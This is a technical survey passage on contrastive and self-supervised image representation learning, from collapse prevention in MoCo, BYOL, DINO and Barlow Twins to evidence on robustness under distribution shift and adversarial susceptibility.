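InfoNCE prevents collapse because giving every input the same features would make the negatives as similar to the anchor as the positive is. With three negatives, each of the four candidates would then have a probability of one quarter, and the loss would be log 4, or about 1.39, at any temperature, which is higher than both losses in the example.

A contrastive method usually needs many negatives, so that some resemble the anchor closely enough to make the task hard. SimCLR gets them from large batches. A batch of 8,192 photographs provides 16,382 negatives for each anchor, but needs more memory than an ordinary machine has.

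MoCo gets many negatives without a large batch by storing the vectors from recent batches in a queue, where new vectors replace the oldest at each step (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*). The stored vectors are only useful if they remain comparable with new ones while the encoder changes, so a second encoder computes them. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, as in I-JEPA's teacher, and keep 99.9% of their old value at each step.

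Chen, Fan and colleagues created MoCo v2 by adding SimCLR's blurring and two-layer head to MoCo. With batches of 256 images and 200 passes over ImageNet, MoCo v2 reached 67.5% accuracy on the linear probe. SimCLR reached 61.9% with the same batch size and 66.6% with batches of 8,192.

MoCo v3 dropped the queue because Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that it added little once a batch held about 4,096 images. They also switched to transformers and found that training could fail briefly and then recover. These failures lowered accuracy by around one to three points, but the final result still looked respectable, so the loss would go unnoticed without a more stable run for comparison. Freezing the network's first layer at its random starting values raised accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Such hidden failures make pretraining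 methods harder to compare, because a small difference between two encoders may come from an unstable run.

Networks can solve contrastive tasks through shortcuts, as they can with older pretext tasks. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread over the images on one processor. These statistics can reveal which views belong together. To prevent this, MoCo shuffles images between processors, while SimCLR computes the statistics over the images on all processors.

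### Preventing collapse without negatives

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, asked whether negatives were needed. They started with a randomly initialized network, whose features gave a linear-probe accuracy of 1.4% on ImageNet. They then trained a second network to predict those features from a different view of the same image, and the second network's own features reached 18.8%.

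Their method, BYOL, repeats this improvement throughout training. A student network sees one view and predicts the output of a slowly averaged teacher, like I-JEPA's, that sees the other. Only the student has an extra component, the predictor *q*. With *z* for the student's projected vector and *z*′ for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BYOL}}=\left\lVert\frac{q(z)}{\lVert q(z)\rVert}-\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert^2=2-2\,s(q(z),z')$$

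Training adjusts only the student and its predictor. A constant output would still bring the loss to zero, yet BYOL didn't collapse in Grill and colleagues' experiments. Their hypothesis, which assumes a nearly perfect predictor, is that moving towards a constant output doesn't lower the loss. With such a predictor, the remaining loss is the variation in the teacher's vector that can't be predicted from the student's vector, and discarding information from the student's vector can't reduce that variation.

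SimSiam removes the slow teacher as well. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, use one encoder for both views and minimise −*s*(*q*(*z*₁), *z*₂) plus the same term with the views swapped. In each term, they treat the second argument (here *z*₂) as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. After 100 passes over ImageNet, the linear probe scored 67.7%. When they let the gradient flow through *z*₂, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once and accuracy was 0.1%, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the predictor also caused collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the avoidance of collapse to "de-centring", in which the predictor adds a gradient component that counteracts whatever all the feature vectors have in common.

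DINO keeps the slow teacher but drops the predictor. According to Scardecchia, two other operations prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output can be the largest for every image. Sharpening applies a softmax with a low temperature, so that the outputs can't all be equal. The student learns to match the resulting probabilities using a cross-entropy loss.

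SwAV prevents collapse by clustering. It learns a set of vectors *c_k*, called prototypes, and gives each view a code *q*, a set of weights that assigns the view to prototypes. The network predicts the code of each view from the features of the other:

$$L_{\text{SwAV}}=-\sum_k q_{2,k}\log p_{1,k}-\sum_k q_{1,k}\log p_{2,k},\qquad p_{i,k}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot c_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i\cdot c_j/\tau)}$$

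The codes have to divide each batch evenly among the prototypes, so the images can't all end up in one cluster.

Barlow Twins and VICReg, both from 2021, put conditions on the coordinates of the feature vectors. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes their architecture as similar to SimCLR's, so the main difference is the loss. Barlow Twins computes the correlation *C_ij*, across a batch, between coordinate *i* of the first view's vector and coordinate *j* of the second's. It then minimises

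$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

where *λ* sets the balance between the terms. The first makes each coordinate agree across the two views, and the second discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information. A constant coordinate doesn't correlate with anything, so a collapsed encoder would have a high loss. VICReg brings the two views' vectors together directly, penalises any coordinate that varies too little across the batch, and penalises covariance between coordinates.

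Decorrelating the coordinates also counters dimensional collapse, a milder problem in which the vectors differ between inputs but many of their coordinates are redundant. It occurs even in SimCLR, and Scardecchia gives it as a reason for using a projection head. If the redundancy develops mainly in the head, the encoder's features are mostly unaffected.

The long ImageNet runs of these methods, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture, suggest that good features don't require negatives:

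| Method | Main protection against collapse | Passes over ImageNet | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Negatives from the batch | 1,000 | 69.3% |
| MoCo v2 | Negatives from a queue | 800 | 71.1% |
| MoCo v3 | Negatives from the batch | 800 | 73.8% |
| BYOL | Predictor and slow teacher | 1,000 | 74.3% |

Supervised training reached 76.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negatives, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, MoCo v3 has a predictor like BYOL's, and Chen, Xie and He credit most of its improvement to the predictor and the larger batches.

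### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the contrastive goal into two parts. They consider feature vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. Alignment means that two views of one input have nearby features. Uniformity means that the features of all inputs spread evenly over the sphere. In the form they used most often, the two losses are

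$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^{+})}\lVert f(x)-f(x^{+})\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

where *x* and *x*⁺ are two views of one input, while *x* and *y* are independent draws. In the second expectation, a pair with identical features contributes 1 and a pair at right angles only 0.018. A collapsed encoder has perfect alignment, with *L*_align = 0, and the worst possible uniformity, with *L*_uniform = log 1 = 0. Any spread makes *L*_uniform negative.

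They proved that InfoNCE approaches the same two goals as the number of negatives grows. After subtracting log *K*, its limit is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^{-})/\tau}\right]$$

Only perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly uniform spread minimises the second, if an encoder can achieve one. The two goals conflict on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly.

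To test whether these properties matter downstream, Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of photographs. The most accurate encoders had low alignment and uniformity losses. Wang and Isola then continued training an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature. Improving only alignment or only uniformity made it less accurate, while improving both made it more accurate. When alignment had far more weight than uniformity, the encoder collapsed.

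Training can also minimise the two losses directly instead of using InfoNCE. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.6%, but on sentences it lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews from 77.5% to 73.8%. The evidence that these two properties are sufficient is therefore stronger for images than for text. An even spread may also make features easier to attack, as Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*.

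### False negatives

Uniformity spreads out individual images, but most downstream tasks are about classes. Without labels, the training program treats two photographs of the same breed of dog as a negative pair, known as a false negative, and pushes their features apart. A batch of 4,096 photographs contains about four others of the anchor's class if there are 1,000 equally common classes, and about 410 if there are ten.

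A low temperature can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, suppose negative A is another dog of the anchor's breed, which would explain its similarity of 0.6. At *τ* = 0.1, 99% of the push then separates two images that a classifier should put in the same class.

Gupta and colleagues measured how well contrastive training separates classes on CIFAR-10. They divided the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.19 after contrastive training without labels and 1.98 after a supervised version that uses labels to pull images of the same class together.

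*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) summarises an explanation from earlier theoretical work for why contrastive features separate classes despite these false negatives. Strong random alterations can make views of two different cats look nearly the same. Aligning each cat's features with those of its own views then also brings the two cats' features closer together. With weak alterations, the views of different cats rarely overlap, and accuracy falls.

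One remedy for false negatives adjusts the loss to account for same-class pairs among the negatives. Others try to detect these pairs and leave them out, which Gupta and colleagues do gradually during training. Methods such as BYOL, SimSiam and DINO have no negative pairs, so the problem doesn't arise in this form. SwAV has none either, but Gupta and colleagues note that it still favours a uniform spread of representations because it divides inputs evenly among clusters.

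### What the choice of views decides

Positive pairs are the only information in contrastive training about which inputs belong together. To keep the loss low, the network has to ignore whatever differs between the two views and use what they share. Whoever chooses the alterations, usually called augmentations, therefore specifies which differences shouldn't matter. This choice adds human knowledge about the task even though no one labels the images.

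If random cropping is the only augmentation, the network can match two crops of a photograph by simply counting their colours, which are usually similar. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues blocked this shortcut by distorting the colours of each view. Raising the distortion from an eighth of their standard strength to full strength increased SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Grill and colleagues report that BYOL loses much less accuracy than SimCLR when cropping is the only augmentation. They suspect this is largely because BYOL has no negatives, meaning other images to reject, which makes matching colours less useful.

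The choice of negatives also affects what the network learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a speech recording, then tested how well its features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the network could reject most of the mixed-speaker negatives by voice alone, but had to represent what the person said to reject the same-speaker ones.

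The encoder doesn't become fully invariant to the augmentations, because the loss applies after the projection head. To see what the head removes, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues added rotation and noise to the augmentations and trained small classifiers to detect them:

| What the classifier had to identify | Guessing | From the encoder's features | From the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
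| Whether noise had been added | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Whether the image was in colour | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The head discarded nearly all information about rotation, but the encoder kept much of it. The retained information makes the encoder's features useful for more tasks, and a probe on them was over 10 points more accurate than one on the head's output. Because the encoder can keep information that the head discards, adding noise during pretraining doesn't guarantee features unaffected by noise, and a downstream classifier can still come to depend on it.

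Invariance should help under distribution shift when the shift changes a property that the augmentations also change and that doesn't affect the label. Suppose a hospital buys a camera that renders colours differently. An encoder trained to match views with different colours should cope better with the new images if the diagnosis doesn't depend on colour. If the diagnosis depends on how red the tissue is, the same augmentation trains the encoder to discard information that the diagnosis requires. The same applies to rotation, since turning a satellite image rarely changes its label, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

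There is little reason to expect augmentations to make a model robust to changes in a feature that both views always share, unless they happen to make the old and new data look alike. Contrastive training can even strengthen the model's representation of such a feature. If the photographs come from two microscopes, as the zebrafish images did, both views of a photograph have the same microscope's lighting. Recognising that lighting helps the model reject the negatives from the other microscope, which are about half of them.

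Results on ordinary data don't show how much useful information the standard augmentations remove. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues compared probes on SimCLR features with probes on supervised features. SimCLR scored lower on bird species (48.4% against 56.4%), as it might if it had lost information about colour. But it scored slightly higher on flowers, where colour should also matter, and almost 9 points lower on car models, where colour should matter little. Fine-tuning removed the deficit on birds.

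Very strong augmentations can also destroy the content that the views should share. Some CIFAR-10 images contain completely black or white regions, and Luo and colleagues point out that a small crop of one looks the same whatever the image shows. Matching these crops brings different classes together. The usual contrastive augmentations also moved the training images about six times further from the unaltered test images than the milder augmentations common in supervised adversarial training did. The encoder then learns mostly from images unlike those it will process in use, and Luo and colleagues found this especially harmful when the views also include adversarial changes.

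### The ideas behind DINOv2 and DINOv3

The best-known recent image encoders of this kind build on DINO, which trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. They don't use InfoNCE, so evidence about their robustness is not direct evidence about contrastive learning in the strict sense. Their views come from multi-crop, a strategy SwAV introduced, which takes two large crops and several small ones from each image. In DINO, the student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones, so the student has to predict the features of most of the scene from a small part of it.

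DINOv2 adds masked prediction, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches. It also applies SwAV's balanced assignment to the teacher's outputs and includes a loss term that spreads apart the features in a batch, much as uniformity requires.

In DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues scaled this algorithm up to a network with 7 billion weights. They found that when large models are trained for a long time, the features of individual patches gradually get worse, though the features of whole images remain good. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image with those from an earlier version of the network, and penalises the difference. The individual features can still change as long as the similarities between patches stay close to the earlier ones.

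## The view that features learned without labels hold up better under distribution shift

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A supervised network can predict every label just by recognising grass, which brings its loss close to zero. Further training then does little to teach it what a cow looks like, so it may label a cow on a beach as a camel. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call this kind of objective target-driven, because the network needs only enough information to predict the target.

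Proponents of this view call self-supervised objectives input-driven because the loss depends on how well the features represent the image itself. A network that has to match two crops of a photograph of a cow on grass, or rebuild the photograph from its features, still benefits from encoding the cow after it has encoded the grass. If the grass later stops predicting the label, the features still contain usable information about the cow.

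This is a reason to expect richer features, but it doesn't guarantee them. A contrastive network can also learn just a simple feature that solves its task, as SimCLR does when it matches crops by colour. The argument therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Why the linear head was retrained

A classifier can fail under shift even if its encoder has kept the right features. The linear classifier on top, or head, may put all its weight on the grass because grass was sufficient in training. To separate the two kinds of failure, Shi and colleagues trained two heads on each frozen encoder *f*. One, *c_i*, learned from the ordinary training data. The other, *c_o*, learned from a small labelled sample of the shifted data. With acc_*i* for accuracy on ordinary test data and acc_*o* for accuracy on shifted test data, they defined

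$$b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$$

$$s=\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

The linear head bias *b* is how much accuracy on shifted data improves when the head is retrained. The shift sensitivity *s* is the remaining loss relative to ordinary data, which is attributed to the encoder. For example, on one set of tissue images, the self-supervised encoders averaged 91.4% accuracy on ordinary data and 81.0% on shifted data with the ordinary head. Retraining the head raised accuracy on shifted data to 89.8%, so *b* is 8.8 points and *s* is 1.6.

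The sum *b* + *s* is the plain drop in accuracy with the ordinary head. Shi and colleagues call it "effective robustness", but Taori and colleagues use that name for a different quantity, measured against a baseline.

### Eight methods on six datasets

The study compared SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL with one supervised network and four autoencoders, which compress an image into a feature vector and then reconstruct the image from it. All eight methods used the same augmentations on each dataset, so a difference between SimCLR and the supervised network can't simply come from stronger colour distortion in SimCLR's training.

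Two of the datasets are artificial. MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, while in the shifted data the pairs are random. CdSprites contains simple shapes whose colour depends on their shape in training but not in the shifted data.

Two more datasets contain natural shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains breast cancer, and the shifted images come from a different hospital. In FMoW, the task is to identify the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and the score is the accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. Shi and colleagues made the last two datasets by subsampling Camelyon17 and FMoW so that the hospital or region predicted the label. With this correlation at full strength in Camelyon17, every benign training patch came from hospitals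 1 and 2 and every malignant one from hospital 3.

The table gives the average of the three self-supervised methods first and the supervised network second. Subtracting *b* gives the figures for the ordinary head.

| Dataset | Shifted accuracy, retrained head | Shifted accuracy, ordinary head | Shift sensitivity *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 86.1% / 51.5% | 51.3% / 50.7% | 13.7 / 47.6 |
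| CdSprites, shape | 82.7% / 44.0% | 33.4% / 33.3% | 17.3 / 56.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 89.8% / 86.8% | 81.0% / 79.4% | 1.6 / 3.5 |
| Camelyon17, hospital predicts label | 80.9% / 73.4% | 76.8% / 67.5% | 6.3 / 10.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 29.6% / 35.6% | 22.3% / 28.7% | 9.1 / 37.7 |
| FMoW, region predicts label | 26.9% / 25.7% | 19.7% / 20.4% | 9.3 / 12.3 |

MNIST-CIFAR gives the clearest support for the argument. With the supervised encoder, a linear head told cars from planes with 51.5% accuracy, barely above chance, so the encoder had kept almost nothing about the photograph that the head could use. The self-supervised encoders had kept most of that information, and the autoencoders reached 79.9%. Network width is unlikely to explain the gap. The supervised network was narrower than the self-supervised ones because each method's settings came from a separate search, but the plain autoencoder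 was just as narrow as the supervised network and still scored 81.1%.

With the ordinary head, however, every kind of encoder performs at chance on both artificial datasets. A developer with no labelled examples from the shifted data would have gained nothing from self-supervised pretraining here. Shi and colleagues note that earlier work, which did not retrain the head, concluded that contrastive methods do not avoid shortcuts.

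A smaller drop in accuracy can be misleading. On FMoW, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 35.6%, while that of the self-supervised encoders fell from 38.7% to 29.6%. The supervised network lost about four times as many points but was still more accurate on the shifted images, with either head. Shi and colleagues argue that low sensitivity matters in itself, because ordinary test accuracy then indicates how a model will do after deployment. But the autoencoders had both the lowest sensitivity on FMoW (5.0) and the lowest accuracy (22.8%).

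On Camelyon17, the three self-supervised methods average 3 points higher than supervised training, but they range from 86.7% for SimSiam to 92.7% for SimCLR, so the choice of method matters more than the average advantage. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?*, a workshop version, describes self-supervised models in its abstract as "consistently more robust to distribution shifts", but the FMoW accuracies do not support so strong a claim.

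The best practical evidence for the view comes from Camelyon17 when the hospital predicts the label. The self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one by 9.3 points with the ordinary head, so the advantage doesn't depend on labelled shifted data. The estimate is noisy, since the supervised result varied by about 6 points between runs and BYOL beat it by only 1.4 points with the retrained head. When the correlation was half as strong, the two approaches were about equal with the ordinary head (77.8% and 78.1%).

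### How often supervised encoders lose the second feature

The argument assumes that one feature predicts every training label. If even a few cows stand on sand, a network that relies on the background makes mistakes, and it can reduce its loss by learning features of the cows themselves. Shi and colleagues tested this on CdSprites by weakening the correlation between colour and shape. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a retrained head predicted the shape perfectly from both the supervised and the self-supervised features. The supervised encoder lost information about shape only when the correlation was complete.

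Other experiments with retrained heads suggest that supervised encoders often keep the second feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset where most land birds appear over land and most water birds over water. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network with ordinary supervised training, and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 68.8%. They then retrained only the head, on held-out images with equal numbers of each combination. That accuracy rose to 91.1%, because the encoder had already learned enough about the birds but the original head had made poor use of it.

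*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) repeated the test with networks trained from scratch, whose features could not have come from ImageNet pretraining. Retraining the head still worked well on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people are women. It worked much less well on Waterbirds, which has only 4,800 training images. Supervised training alone can therefore preserve the second feature, at least when there is enough data and some examples break the correlation.

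These results narrow the claim. For FMoW and Camelyon17, Shi and colleagues trained the new head on 10% of the shifted test split, with labels. This is a fair test of what an encoder has learned, but a developer who can label that many images from the new hospital or region can also use them to repair a supervised classifier. The advantage of features learned without labels should be largest when a shortcut predicts the training labels almost perfectly and some labelled examples without the shortcut become available later.

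### Distorting whole downstream datasets

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tests many more encoders, using artificial distortions. Each experiment takes an encoder pretrained on clean ImageNet images and applies one fixed distortion to an entire downstream dataset. Gamma distortion changes each colour value *x*, between 0 and 255, to

$$255\left(\frac{x}{255}\right)^{\gamma}$$

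rounded to a whole number. A mid-grey of 128 becomes a light 222 at *γ* = 0.2 and a nearly black 8 at *γ* = 5. Global shuffling rearranges the patches of an image and destroys the overall layout. Local shuffling instead rearranges the pixels inside each patch and destroys fine detail.

The classifier compares a test image's features with those of labelled training images and takes a weighted vote among the closest. Because the distortion covers the whole dataset, the training images are distorted too. As with the retrained head, the experiment measures how much usable information the features still contain, not how well a classifier built on clean images would perform on distorted ones.

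Among ResNet-50 encoders, the relative drop averaged over five datasets was 39.8% and 40.7% for two supervised versions, and between 32.8% and 36.5% for all nine self-supervised versions. The next table compares one of the supervised versions with four of the self-supervised ones. It also gives accuracy on two of the datasets, averaged over the six distortion settings.

| ResNet-50 encoder | Average relative drop | CIFAR-10, distorted | Car models, clean | Car models, distorted |
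|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 13.1% |
| BYOL | 35.6% | 61.9% | 22.5% | 12.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| SimCLR v2 | 36.5% | 58.5% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 32.8% | 58.5% | 13.1% | 8.3% |

MoCo v2 loses the least accuracy when car images are distorted, but it also has the lowest accuracy on them. Its accuracy on clean car images is only equal to the supervised encoder's accuracy on distorted ones. BYOL and Barlow Twins are better evidence for the view, since both beat the supervised encoder on distorted CIFAR-10 images and roughly match it on distorted car images.

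The transformers show a larger advantage. These results are for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs:

| Transformer encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on distorted images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 79.9% | 40.8% | 49.0% |
| DeiT, supervised | 78.2% | 48.7% | 37.7% |
| MoCo v3 | 82.3% | 52.5% | 36.2% |
| DINO | 83.9% | 55.7% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 53.7% | 38.1% | 29.0% |

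DINO was the most accurate encoder on both clean and distorted images, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of score. MAE again had a small drop but low accuracy, and on STL-10 its drop was slightly larger than either supervised model's. The two supervised transformers differ by 11 points in relative drop, while DeiT and DINO differ by only 4, so how a supervised model is trained can matter more than whether the training uses labels.

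The encoders in both tables were downloaded existing models, so their pretraining augmentations were not matched, which makes the comparison weaker than Shi and colleagues' on that point. Gamma distortion isn't one of the usual augmentations, but random colour changes alter brightness and contrast, so they may prepare an encoder for it. Fine-tuning all the weights preserved the general pattern, except that Barlow Twins then lost slightly more accuracy than the supervised network. When the pretraining images were distorted instead, the result often reversed.

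The paper offers a partial explanation based on uniformity, the even spread of features that Wang and Isola described. Supervised training pulls images of one class close together and may discard differences within the class that would help when images are distorted. In a test of this explanation, adding a small uniformity term to the loss of a supervised CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy from 39.7% to 44.3% on globally shuffled images and from 37.9% to 42.2% on locally shuffled images, with clean accuracy unchanged at 94.2%. Rewarding less uniform features lowered accuracy on distorted images. These results fit the idea that supervised training discards too much, but they also mean that a network trained with labels can gain some of the same robustness.

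### Common corruptions

In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) froze six self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders, trained a linear head on each using clean ImageNet images, and tested them on 19 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Average error on corrupted images ranged from 70.5% for SwAV to 76.0% for SimCLR, compared with 24.7% to 33.1% on clean images. The methods differed most under mild corruption and all performed about equally poorly at the highest severity.

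The study's comparison between six self-supervised encoders and a supervised ResNet-50 is probably invalid. All six appear to beat the ResNet-50's score of 76.7, but that score comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. For five of the six self-supervised encoders, the number under the same heading equals the plain average error. Because AlexNet's error is below 100%, the supervised network's plain error must be lower than 76.7%. The study is useful for ranking self-supervised methods, but it provides no sound evidence that they beat supervised training.

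A better comparison shows little difference. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested eight self-supervised encoders with linear heads against 24 supervised networks on twelve distortions. Five of the eight fell within the range of the supervised networks. The other three, SimCLR models of different sizes, did much better on uniform noise, low contrast and images with the coarse detail filtered out. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether the contrastive objective or SimCLR's augmentations caused the improvement. Their larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), reported "only marginal differences" between supervised and self-supervised models.

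They also compared which images each network got wrong. The errors of self-supervised and supervised networks overlapped as much as errors within either group, both on images reduced to edges or silhouettes and on images that combined one object's texture with another's shape. Most of the self-supervised networks also classified objects mainly by texture, as supervised networks do. If training without labels led a classifier to use very different features, its mistakes would probably differ more. The encoders may still contain additional features that a head trained on clean ImageNet doesn't use, and retraining the head is meant to reveal whether they do.

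### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent replication on images uses pictures from a generative model. For Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, the aim was to vary realistic shifts gradually. They added small trained modules to an image generator so that they could turn up snow, fog or a painting style in steps while mostly preserving the object. The benchmark has 14 shifts and about 192,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. For each shift, the score compares the extra errors a network makes with the extra errors AlexNet makes:

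$$\frac{\sum_{k}(E_{k}-E_{0})}{\sum_{k}(E^{\text{Alex}}_{k}-E^{\text{Alex}}_{0})}$$

where *E_k* is the error at severity *k* and *E*₀ the error without the shift. The final score is the average over shifts. A score of 1 means that a network deteriorates as much as AlexNet, and lower is better. These results are for transformers of the same size, with the self-supervised ones fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images:

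| Training before the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, standard recipe | 0.926 |
| MAE | 0.732 |
| Supervised, larger ImageNet-21k first | 0.722 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.669 |
| DINO | 0.636 |
| Supervised, DeiT3 recipe | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. That holds for DINO and MoCo v3, but not MAE. DeiT3, a more modern recipe for supervised training, beats all three, so much of the gap between DINO and the standard supervised network could come from an outdated baseline. The comparison may also favour DINO because features from its successor, DINOv2, helped filter out generated images that no longer showed the right object. And since the score measures only the increase in errors, it can't be used to tell which network was most accurate on the shifted images.

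Outside images, the most recent evidence supports a more modest version of the view. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, studied graphs, in which each node might be a financial transaction or a member of a social network. The task is to classify nodes when the test data come from a later period or a different network. They trained one encoder with labels and another with a self-supervised objective, and combined the two feature vectors for each node:

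$$z=z_{\text{sup}}+g\odot z_{\text{self}}$$

The gate *g* is computed from both vectors and has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which controls how much of the self-supervised vector to add at that coordinate. An extra loss term keeps the two sets of features compatible.

Combining supervised features with features learned without labels consistently outperformed strong supervised methods designed for shifted data, on four benchmarks and with two different self-supervised objectives. Hao and colleagues attribute the gain to information that the supervised encoder lacks. They still use the supervised features as the base, because features learned without labels may retain much that is irrelevant to the task, and the augmentations may have removed something it needs.

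## The view that contrastive training makes features easier to attack

An encoder that performs well on shifted data can still be easy to attack, because an attacker looks for worst-case inputs. Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastive training without labels makes features easier to attack than supervised training does. They attribute this to false negatives, which are same-class pairs that contrastive training pushes apart.

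### From false negatives to successful attacks

According to this argument, false negatives spread the features of individual images evenly over the sphere, which leaves the classes poorly separated. Many images would then lie near a decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the classifier's answer changes, so a small change to an image could push it across.

Only the claim that contrastive training spreads representations evenly rests on a proof. Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE favours uniformity as the number of negatives grows. The proof covers the vectors the loss compares, usually the projection head's outputs, and the encoder's features may be spread less evenly.

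For class separation, Gupta and colleagues offer a geometric sketch. Suppose *N* images from *C* classes share a sphere of surface area *A*. Each class gets an area of about *A*/*C*. With labels, training can shrink a class towards a single point, so the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them can grow without limit. Without labels, each image keeps its own share of the surface, *A*/*N*, which limits the ratio to about

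$$\frac{A/C}{A/N}=\frac{N}{C}$$

The measurements support the claim better than the geometric sketch does. The sketch treats areas as distances and takes the gap between neighbouring images as the typical distance within a class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so *N*/*C* is 5,000, but the measured ratio was 1.19 without labels and 1.98 with them.

*Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) provides further support. Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained MoCo using labels only to discard negatives from the anchor's own class, and features of the same class moved closer together. They also found that false negatives made up a growing share of the most similar negatives as ordinary training went on, because better features represent images of the same class more similarly.

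The step from poor separation to easy attacks is intuition. Let *m* be the distance from an image's features to the nearest decision boundary, and suppose that a change *δ* to the image moves its features by at most *L*‖*δ*‖. A successful attack then needs

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{m}{L}$$

Gupta and colleagues' argument concerns *m*, but contrastive training may also affect *L*, because learning to match altered copies of an image could make the features move less when an attacker alters it. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) report both effects in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*: contrastive features resisted adversarial changes better than supervised ones but separated the classes less well. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

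### Matched training on small photographs

In their best-controlled experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the CIFAR datasets for 1,000 passes each and averaged the results of five runs. The augmentations were the same, except that the network trained with cross-entropy had weaker colour distortion. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-sized step in the direction that raises the loss, and with the stronger AutoAttack suite.

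| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Relative drop, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, supervised cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 84% |
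| CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive | 68.9% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 87% |

The self-supervised network did worst by either score on both datasets. The most informative comparison is with supervised contrastive training, which uses labels but has a similar loss. It did 10.6 points better than self-supervised training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. However, the tight class clusters it produces are not a dependable defence. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training did slightly worse than cross-entropy under five of the six attack settings.

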